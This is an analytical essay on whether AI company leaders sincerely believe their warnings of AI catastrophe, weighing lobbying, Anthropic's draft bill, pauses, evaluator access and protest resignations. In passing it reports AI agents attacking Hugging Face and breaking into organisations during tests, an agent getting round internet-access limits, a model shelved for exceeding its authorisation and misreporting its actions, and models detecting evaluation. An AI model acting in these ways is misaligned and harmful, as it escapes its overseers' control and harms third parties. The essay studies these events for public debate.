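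Anthropic's own policy framework, published in June 2026, would also exempt small companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that it would apply only to companies that develop very large models and either take in over $500 million a year from AI or put over $1 billion a year into AI research. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, complained that the later draft bill set a lower threshold for what counts as an advanced model and could affect much of Silicon Valley, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). He may be right about the draft, but the framework's thresholds are hard to reconcile with a plan to drive out small rivals.

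OpenAI's record fits the capture theory even less well, because the company has often resisted the rules in question. Belshaw's *AIs and alignment with human values* quotes a critic who says that OpenAI lobbied for less regulation while publicly advocating more. That is a general accusation, and the company's position on a specific bill is stronger evidence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI wrote to lawmakers to object to the bill's language on AI and suggested a requirement closer to one in Illinois. A company that had spread alarm to get strict rules would be unlikely to argue against them. The record suggests instead that OpenAI calls for regulation in general but often objects to specific rules.

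Anthropic also lobbies for things that have little to do with safety. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in California over the past year to support building data centres. In July, Newsquawk relayed a report by the news site Punchbowl that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The delay shows how much influence one company had over the rules for its own industry, but it is not evidence of regulatory capture on its own, because a company can hold up a bill for being too weak as well as for being too strict.

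### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing congressional offices a draft federal bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators would review each company and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. The companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

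The obvious comparison is with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) and thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* describe the main differences.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce must persuade a federal judge | Commerce secretary can issue emergency orders |
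| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce, no licence | Need a licence |
| Government power to write detailed rules | Almost none | Strong |
| Evaluators' access to company information | Better provisions | Weaker provisions |
| Effect on state laws | Overrides more of them | Overrides fewer |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He thought it wild that evaluators would need no licence, because they would then compete to offer the companies the cheapest and least troublesome reviews. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, thought passing Anthropic's draft would leave people less protected than they are now.

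Some of the criticism of Anthropic was unfair. The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came from existing California law, shocking as it sounds, and Obernolte and Trahan had used the same numbers in their June draft. The procedure for stopping a model is harder to defend. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that the commerce secretary would have to approve a detailed case and show that nothing less restrictive would work. A judge would give the government's view no special weight, and an order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

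Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would be enough for a government to act under the draft law, because the draft requires a danger that is "present or impending". A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, sixteen million times the threshold of 50. A government that believed Amodei's figure of 25% might therefore have been unable to act on it under the law his company proposed.

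The draft would also have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including most of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. In June the company had asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). In its framework, Anthropic said such a law should meet or exceed the strongest measures proposed there. Critics answered that the October draft was weaker than the framework, so by Anthropic's own test it should not have overridden state laws. The draft listed the power to halt a dangerous model among those the states would lose. Wiblin notes that this clause was not connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so the states would have kept the power, apparently by mistake.

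Anthropic first responded that the bill reflected proposals it had made openly since June. On 18 October Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government, gave a longer reply, which thezvi reproduces and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to rewrite the language on state laws, reconsider the thresholds and look for ways to stop companies shopping for lenient evaluators. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did. He pointed out that a court could stop a company using a dangerous model internally, and that companies would have to report when a model broke out and gained access to outside systems. thezvi found the reply otherwise inadequate but agreed that the power over internal use was a big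 improvement on earlier rules. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but attributed the trouble to communication.

Anthropic had some reason to fear a government with broad powers. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock, Wiblin and the journalist Kelsey Piper all see this fear as a likely motive for the high bar. Wiblin objects that a company that distrusted the president could have left states the power to halt models, or let state attorneys general go to the same court. Cimino answers that some members of Congress won't vote for any AI law unless it limits regulation. That may explain why the draft restricted the states, but a large company that simply preferred one lenient regulator to fifty would give the same explanation.

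The episode does not support the usual charge of regulatory capture, that companies exaggerate a danger to obtain harsh laws, because Anthropic's draft was much milder than its warnings would justify. But the critics have a case if capture means shaping rules to serve an industry's leading firms, because the draft would have left those firms largely free to decide for themselves when a model was too dangerous. The draft was written for negotiation and was not a final position, and Anthropic had not published a revised text by late October. Still, what Anthropic asked for privately is better evidence of how commercial interests affect it than what Amodei says about extinction, because the company could be protecting itself even if he is sincere.

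### The interests of sceptics and outside critics

People who say the danger is exaggerated often have money at stake too. When Transformer published Trump's draft order against state AI laws, it noted that one of the order's legal arguments closely resembled an idea from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Venture capitalists invest in the start-ups that strict rules might burden, so they gain if people dismiss warnings as a plot by large companies. Meta put $65 million into politics before the 2026 midterms as part of a campaign against AI regulation, though it later withdrew $25 million. Neither the sceptics' financial interests nor Amodei's shares show that their arguments are wrong.

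Chip makers profit from AI whoever builds it. Anthropic has committed to spend $800 billion or more on computing power, and a long slowdown in training would threaten orders on that scale. Nvidia, which sells the leading AI chips, also bought shares in Anthropic's private sale. When bond investors lost confidence in CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, assured people that all would be well. Newcomer's *Investors Turn on Data Center Builders* described him as "deeply invested, both literally and figuratively" in CoreWeave's success. Huang was talking about financial risk, but a chip maker can be expected to lean towards optimism about the risk of extinction too.

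Yann LeCun said in 2024 that he wasn't worried about AI, before the founding of the $3 billion AI company he now runs. Alexander mentions the company as if it explained LeCun's view. If early statements are evidence of Amodei's sincerity, they must also be evidence of LeCun's. LeCun's are weaker evidence than those Amodei made in 2013, because he worked for Meta in 2024 and so already had an interest in people not worrying about AI. But they are still a reason to think that his scepticism led him to start the company, rather than the reverse.

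Outside critics depend on grants, donors and audiences. Alexander, thezvi and Wiblin all write or broadcast for people who already take AI risk seriously and who might stop following a commentator who decided that the danger had passed. Bender is publicly known as a critic of AI hype and would face a similar loss if she changed her mind. None of them has anything like $20 billion at stake, but a small organisation may need its next grant more than a billionaire needs another billion.

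The Future of Life Institute's funding of the *Bulletin*'s AI project is an example of this at a publication with a long record of independence. The *Bulletin*'s *The AI Power Trip* (2025) describes the project as a study of how AI developers are gaining control over government, energy and the military. The Institute campaigns on AI risk, so it had a reason to want the subject covered and, presumably, covered critically. To its credit, the *Bulletin* disclosed the funding, though in Cain's experiments listeners who were told of a bias still did not allow for it enough. Readers can reasonably trust the facts in such a series, which they can check, while remembering that the funder had an interest in which facts the reporters looked for.

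The money that supports outsiders may also come from the industry. Musk gave $10 million to AI safety after attending the field's first large conference, in Puerto Rico, and later founded AI companies. If Anthropic's seven founders keep their pledge, they will give away more than $110 billion at the first day's share prices. If even a small part of that goes to groups that study the dangers of AI, some of the people best placed to criticise Anthropic from outside will rely on money from its shares.

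## Whether AI companies act on their warnings

Listeners who can't tell how a fortune affects a leader's judgement can still watch what he does. Many people are convinced that if the leaders of AI companies really thought AI might kill everyone, they would stop building it. Coxon expected this reply when he resigned from Anthropic. In his post, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, whereas those at Anthropic had, and trusted nobody else to be responsible.

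### "If they believed it, they would stop"

The objection rests on three claims: a sincere believer would stop, one company stopping would reduce the danger, and a company that carries on therefore doesn't believe its warnings.

Whether someone who sincerely believes AI is dangerous would stop building it depends on exactly what he believes. Someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone, whoever built it, would have no good reason to build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei says that the risk depends heavily on developers' choices and that the right ones can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Someone with his view can fear AI and still build it, much as a surgeon can fear for a patient and still operate, although the surgeon's patient has agreed to the operation.

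Amodei says that if Anthropic came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, "we would stop". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. This complaint is fair, because unless listeners know what evidence would make Amodei stop, they can't distinguish him from someone who would never stop.

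Anthropic once tried holding back alone. In the summer of 2022 it had about 50 employees and had just trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei decided not to release it, partly because he feared setting off a race to build bigger systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Restraint by one of today's two leading companies might achieve more than a small company's did, since the other leader would have less reason to hurry.

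Continuing to build the technology does not show disbelief in the warnings either. People often do things they think are dangerous or wrong, and an engineer may believe the warnings but expect her departure to change nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that everyone who disbelieved the warnings would continue, and that 70% of those who believed them would too. A listener who thought a leader was 50% likely to be sincere should then lower that estimate only to about 41% on learning that he hadn't stopped.

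### Staying ahead

Anthropic's side usually replies that a careful company at the front is better than a careless one. Anthropic's leaders also believed that some safety research required models close to the best available. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described one such project, in which Hubinger planned to train a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to see whether standard training methods would remove the deception.

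The other part is influence over rivals. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices because those practices attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. This is his own account, but it has some independent support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies resembling Anthropic's after Anthropic released its own. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

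Some invented figures show how much depends on that admission. Suppose a company leader thinks there is a 24% chance of catastrophe if a rival is first to build a dangerously powerful system, but only a 12% chance if his own, more careful company is first. If he quits, the chance of catastrophe is 24%. If he stays and has a one in three chance of being first, it falls to 20%. On these beliefs he should stay, even though he expects to take part in something that dangerous. But if his presence makes every company hurry, and this adds six percentage points to the danger whoever is first, the chance rises to 26% and he should quit. He should stay only if the extra competition adds less than four points.

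Shaya Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has misjudged this balance. He joined the company in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* on 26 November 2026 (updated 1 December). He believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he argues that if employees think their company is the most likely to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify.

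According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think that pushing towards self-improving AI was desirable. He thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He says Chinese companies have also gained through distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

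Zarkesh's most original argument is that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI, and that this distrust has hampered cooperation. In the invented example, the leader stays only because he thinks his rivals are twice as dangerous as his own company, so he would have no reason to stay if he thought them equally careful. People who see themselves as altruists also have a personal incentive, because they find it very painful to consider that their work may do harm. By Thompson's definition, the wish to think well of one's own work is a secondary interest, and giving 80% of one's shares to charity would not remove it.

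Zarkesh says he did not see the full extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. That admission is honest, but people who leave also have a reason to think that leaving was right. Nobody can measure how fast the AI race would have gone without Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly rivals. When OpenAI launched its new flagship model in November, it advertised in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. But Google and others would have competed with OpenAI anyway.

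Zarkesh has given a reason to think that sincere people could make the danger worse, but even if he is right, he has not shown that Anthropic's leaders are insincere.

### Insincere warnings about real dangers

A listener who decides that the leaders don't believe their own warnings should disregard those warnings and return to roughly the estimate of the danger she had before hearing them. She should go lower only if she thinks the leaders know something reassuring. If an executive had seen the unreleased models and privately felt safe, that would be some evidence that those models were safe, but much weaker evidence about future systems, which he hasn't seen.

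The rest of the evidence doesn't depend on whether Amodei meant what he wrote. For example, the transcripts in which OpenAI's agents planned their attack on Hugging Face would be the same either way. When a speaker's actions contradict his warnings, that is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt him than to doubt the danger.

### The biologists who stopped

Some scientists have done what the objection requires. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg, who chaired a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different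 organisms. They asked scientists everywhere not to give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or to insert DNA from animal viruses, until people understood the hazards better.

The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main method for such work. The signatories could not enforce the pause, but Berg later said that scientists everywhere had observed it. No accident had prompted the pause, which delayed one of the most exciting fields in biology by several months.

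In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of it could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. Precautions for riskier experiments included more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous microbes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

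Berg's group avoided the problem of stopping alone by asking everyone to stop at once. This was easier than it would be in AI because relatively few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and a biologist who cheated could hardly publish the results. An AI company can train a model in private and earn billions from it. Money was beginning to matter in biology too. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the pause, and Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976.

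Critics objected that the scientists at Asilomar had decided both which risks to consider and how to address them. The organisers confined the meeting largely to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. Berg replied that a few days were too short for anything more, and a wider agenda might well have produced no agreement. But people who decide what counts as the danger can also declare that they have dealt with it. Anthropic and OpenAI are open to a similar criticism, since each has chosen the outsiders who will examine it.

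### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it introduced in 2023, Anthropic pledged to hold back models above certain levels of capability until its safety measures were strong enough, even if no other company did the same. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, removing what the Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) describes as a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. Zarkesh counts the pledge among the safety policies that gave way to competition.

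Anthropic had changed its commitments before. In 2023 it had also promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released its first model at the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version of its policy was outdated and that the current one did say what capabilities would require the fourth level. But the company had not set out the detailed warning signs it had promised.

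Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should treat their AI safety commitments as first drafts, which they try out and revise as they learn. (He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic.) This is sensible for technical details, such as which test best shows that a model could help to make a weapon. It is a poor defence of dropping a promise to stop, because such a promise is valuable only if the company keeps it under competitive pressure.

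### Pauses and withheld models

The companies have paused training several times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, a pause that Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* links to the attack on Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round the limits on its internet access. By 17 November it had resumed training after cutting off those models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

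Anthropic and OpenAI have each restricted or withheld a model before it caused any harm. In April Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws in software. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Outsiders could see that OpenAI hadn't released the model, but they had to take its word for the reason. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach "High" on the company's own scale for AI self-improvement, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

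### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with countries such as China.

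Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale, while others thought it far too little. Amodei made clear that pacing development would not mean halting it. He also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so Anthropic risked little by calling for one. Ten days after the essay, the company launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The launch did not contradict the essay, but it would have disappointed readers who expected Amodei to slow down first.

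Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else. By 15 October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish.

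On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can say when OpenAI has refused.

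Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four firms seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The company had reasons to act besides fear of AI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI that same week over the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI linked the agreement to an accord it had signed at the White House.

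### The training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

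Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. They may have risen for other reasons, and Amodei could not have counted on it, but investors seem not to have minded the delay.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and said it would wait 14 days before using any new one to help build its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, as Global News reports in *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*, and he said the company might lengthen its wait. For now, the difference roughly shows how much less Anthropic will do alone than it would ask of everyone.

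The company had been speeding up for months before it took these measures. METR's estimate of that acceleration only runs to October, so it can't show whether the delay has worked. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the delays "costly", but notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months.

### Telling a believer from a pretender

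Judged as costly signals, the acts of restraint in 2026 rank roughly as follows, with the most telling first.

| Act | Trigger | Cost | What outsiders can check | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays training its next model (announced 30 November) | Foresight | At least six weeks; over 100 staff moved | METR's staff may be able to confirm it; the public can't | In force until January or later |
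| Anthropic gives METR employee-like access (15 October) | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack | Risk to secrets and reputation | METR can publish, subject to redactions | METR in place; other evaluators more restricted |
| OpenAI publishes its models' perplexity (late November) | Effort to agree on pacing | Closely guarded information | The figures are public, but hard to verify | Irreversible |
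| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | Internal tests | Nearly two months' delay | Only that no release took place | Successor on sale since 17 November |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview (April) | Tests of its hacking ability | Some lost sales | Who could buy it | Updated since; general release of new frontier models paused |
| OpenAI admits four evaluators (16 November) | The Hugging Face attack and political pressure | Some risk to secrets | Limited reports | Narrower than Altman promised |
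| Both companies pause training (August; OpenAI again in September) | Incidents | Weeks of training | Very little | OpenAI has resumed |
| Amodei calls for an industry slowdown (12 September) | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack | Almost none | The text itself | No binding limit on pace |

The training delay ranks first because no accident forced it, and a company only pretending to be worried would be giving up part of its lead for little more than good publicity. The delay would rank lower if Anthropic had another reason to wait, such as a shortage of computing power, and the public cannot check whether it did.

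Anthropic's decision to let METR in is harder to interpret, because an executive who thought his models were perfectly safe might welcome inspectors. But an executive who was faking concern would worry about what inspectors might hear in the office, and Anthropic knew that METR could publish unwelcome findings.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so a company's figures give competitors a clue about how fast it is improving. Zarkesh calls OpenAI's decision to publish its figures "a true olive branch" because it had no assurance that others would do the same. He also notes that OpenAI may expect a limit based on perplexity to suit it.

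The acts lower in the table have ordinary commercial explanations. A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so a company that didn't fear human extinction might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Almost any company would pause after its software broke into someone else's, even if only because its lawyers advised it.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 may be better evidence than anything in the table. No incident forced it, and TIME reports that it probably cost the company billions of dollars, though Amodei could not have known then how large the market would be. (TIME's co-owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic.) But the company had much less to lose in 2022 than it does now, so its leaders might not make the same choice today.

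The dropped pledge and the new models do less to show whether Anthropic believes its warnings. A company that was only pretending to believe them would have dropped the pledge when it became inconvenient, but so would a sincere company that had decided stopping alone was useless. Dropping the pledge does show that Anthropic's promises about the future are weaker evidence than what it has already given up. Those promises include Amodei's assurance that the company would stop if it came to think AI could not be made safe.

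## AI researchers who resign or break silence to warn

A chief executive who fears AI can delay a model or let inspectors in, but an ordinary researcher can do little more than object or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. A complaint carries more weight if the person making it might leave, but people who can leave easily may not bother to complain. Those who care most about quality are often the first to go, though loyalty keeps some of them inside for longer.

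A researcher can both resign and publish her reasons. Rotblat left Los Alamos but agreed to give a false reason, so his colleagues learned nothing from his departure.

### Officials who resigned in protest

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied American officials who had resigned since 1900. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, summarises their findings and disputes many of them. Weisband and Franck counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government loudly, clearly and under his own name between six months before leaving and two years after. Only 8.7% of those who resigned did so, compared with 53.8% in Britain, where protest did much less harm to a career.

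| | Resigned in protest | Resigned quietly |
|---|---|---|
| United States: later held an equal or higher post | 3% | 20% |
| United States: returned to government at all | 11.8% | 35.8% |
| Britain: later held an equal or higher post | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Weisband and Franck explained the difference by noting that a British minister who resigns is still a member of Parliament, with a platform and a career, while an American cabinet secretary who resigns loses both.

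Shapiro objects that the figures cannot show why a protester failed to return. The protester may have lost interest in government, or the other party may have won the next election. He also doubts that protest is a sign of integrity. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes for his courage in leaving Truman's cabinet, but Truman said that Ickes overrated his own importance and badly wanted to be president. Truman was not neutral, but vanity is a possible motive for any public resignation.

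Staying can take courage too. In 1973, President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire the special prosecutor investigating him over the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left rather than carry out the order. Robert Bork, the next in line, carried it out, but he stayed to hold the department together and appointed a new prosecutor. On Shapiro's account, the departures helped force Nixon to hand over the White House tapes, and Bork's decision to stay kept the investigation going.

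Protest resignations have since become more common. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counted more than 100 officials who resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first term. Common Dreams reports that a watchdog group documented dozens of public protest resignations in his second. Clark found that resignation is most powerful when several senior officials threaten it together to prevent an abuse. She also cites the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes, who argued that resigning over a specific abuse sways public opinion more than resigning in anticipation of future ones.

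AI researchers are in some ways more like British ministers than American officials, because non-profits, universities and rival companies will hire them after they protest. They may give up far more money, though.

### Four people who left

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 after ten years there. He wanted to speak without considering the effect on the company, which he said had acted very responsibly. He disclosed no company secrets. He said he had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of a model can share what each has learned. He had once expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to become cleverer than people, but no longer did. He was 75 and felt he was getting too old for detailed technical work, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have.

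Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024. He left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AI that could match people at most work. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although The New York Times reported that he stood to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

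Vox reported these non-disparagement terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and had his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he expected to lose them when he refused to sign, so his refusal is still strong evidence that he meant what he said. The terms also show why other former employees' silence should not have reassured outsiders.

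Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there and, before that, a longer time at OpenAI. Mills reports that employees had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested, so Coxon received none. If he had stayed two more months, his first shares would have vested less than two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

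Coxon did keep his OpenAI shares. When the political scientist Rob Reich asked him at Stanford University on 9 November why he didn't give them up, Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. People ridiculed him for this online, and a few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports the promise in an interview from 19 November, the day of Anthropic's listing.

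Coxon spent part of that day at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, calling for a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. More than 100 people came, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Kokotajlo, also there, compared building such systems to the work of a comic-book mad scientist. Most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

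David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic in early October 2026. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026) reposts a news report that quotes the essay. Robinson wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that its failures would become more serious as its models became more capable. He thought AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster. He praised his former colleagues as clever people who try to make good choices.

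| | Hinton (Google, 2023) | Kokotajlo (OpenAI, 2024) | Coxon (Anthropic, 2026) | Robinson (OpenAI, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ten years of Google's research | Two years in governance and forecasting | Model training at two companies | Safety team |
| Main claim | AI may surpass people much sooner than he had thought | OpenAI will not act responsibly when it matters most | Both companies are racing and gambling with lives | OpenAI is not careful enough |
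| Gave up | A post near the end of his career | Shares he expected to lose but kept | Anthropic shares that had not vested | His job |
| Limits on speech | Concern for Google while he worked there | A lifelong ban on criticism, which he refused | Duty to keep company secrets | Duty to keep company secrets |
| Later work | Lectures and interviews; Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024 | Runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit | Campaigning; plans to join a non-profit | Essay in The Atlantic |
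| Immediate effect | Worldwide press coverage | OpenAI withdrew the terms | Over 100 million views; colleagues spoke out | Added to a wave of warnings |

Kokotajlo's refusal had the clearest result of the four, because he objected to a contract that OpenAI could change in a week. It probably also made it easier for Robinson to criticise the company two years later, because he did not face the same threat to his shares.

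### What leaving makes more believable

Giving up money to speak is evidence that a speaker is sincere, not that he is right. Leaving should therefore add the most credibility to claims that an insider could hardly get wrong but outsiders can't check, such as what his colleagues say in private. It adds much less to a prediction that AI will kill everyone.

Some factual claims can be checked, so their credibility depends little on what the speaker sacrificed to make them. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without waiting for approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied that the test had used GPT-4, then admitted after the article appeared that it had. Anyone who had dismissed Kokotajlo as an alarmist would have been wrong about the test, even if his forecasts were poor.

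Coxon made few claims of that kind. He told Mills that models now know when people are testing them and think about it, but AI companies had already published examples. His most valuable factual claim was that people at the companies are privately afraid. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Hubinger and Marks confirmed the fear while still working at Anthropic. They did not confirm his further claim that executives choose milder words for the press. Hubinger also said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence produced by AI that improves itself.

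Asked about misconduct, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. According to Reporter.gr's summary of his Wall Street Journal interview, he found the company's safety efforts sincere but thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. A man with a grudge would have been unlikely to make these admissions, so they make the rest of his account more credible. But they also narrow his accusation. When he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was judging the race itself and predicting that Anthropic would later cut corners, so he resigned, in Wittes's terms, in advance of the abuse.

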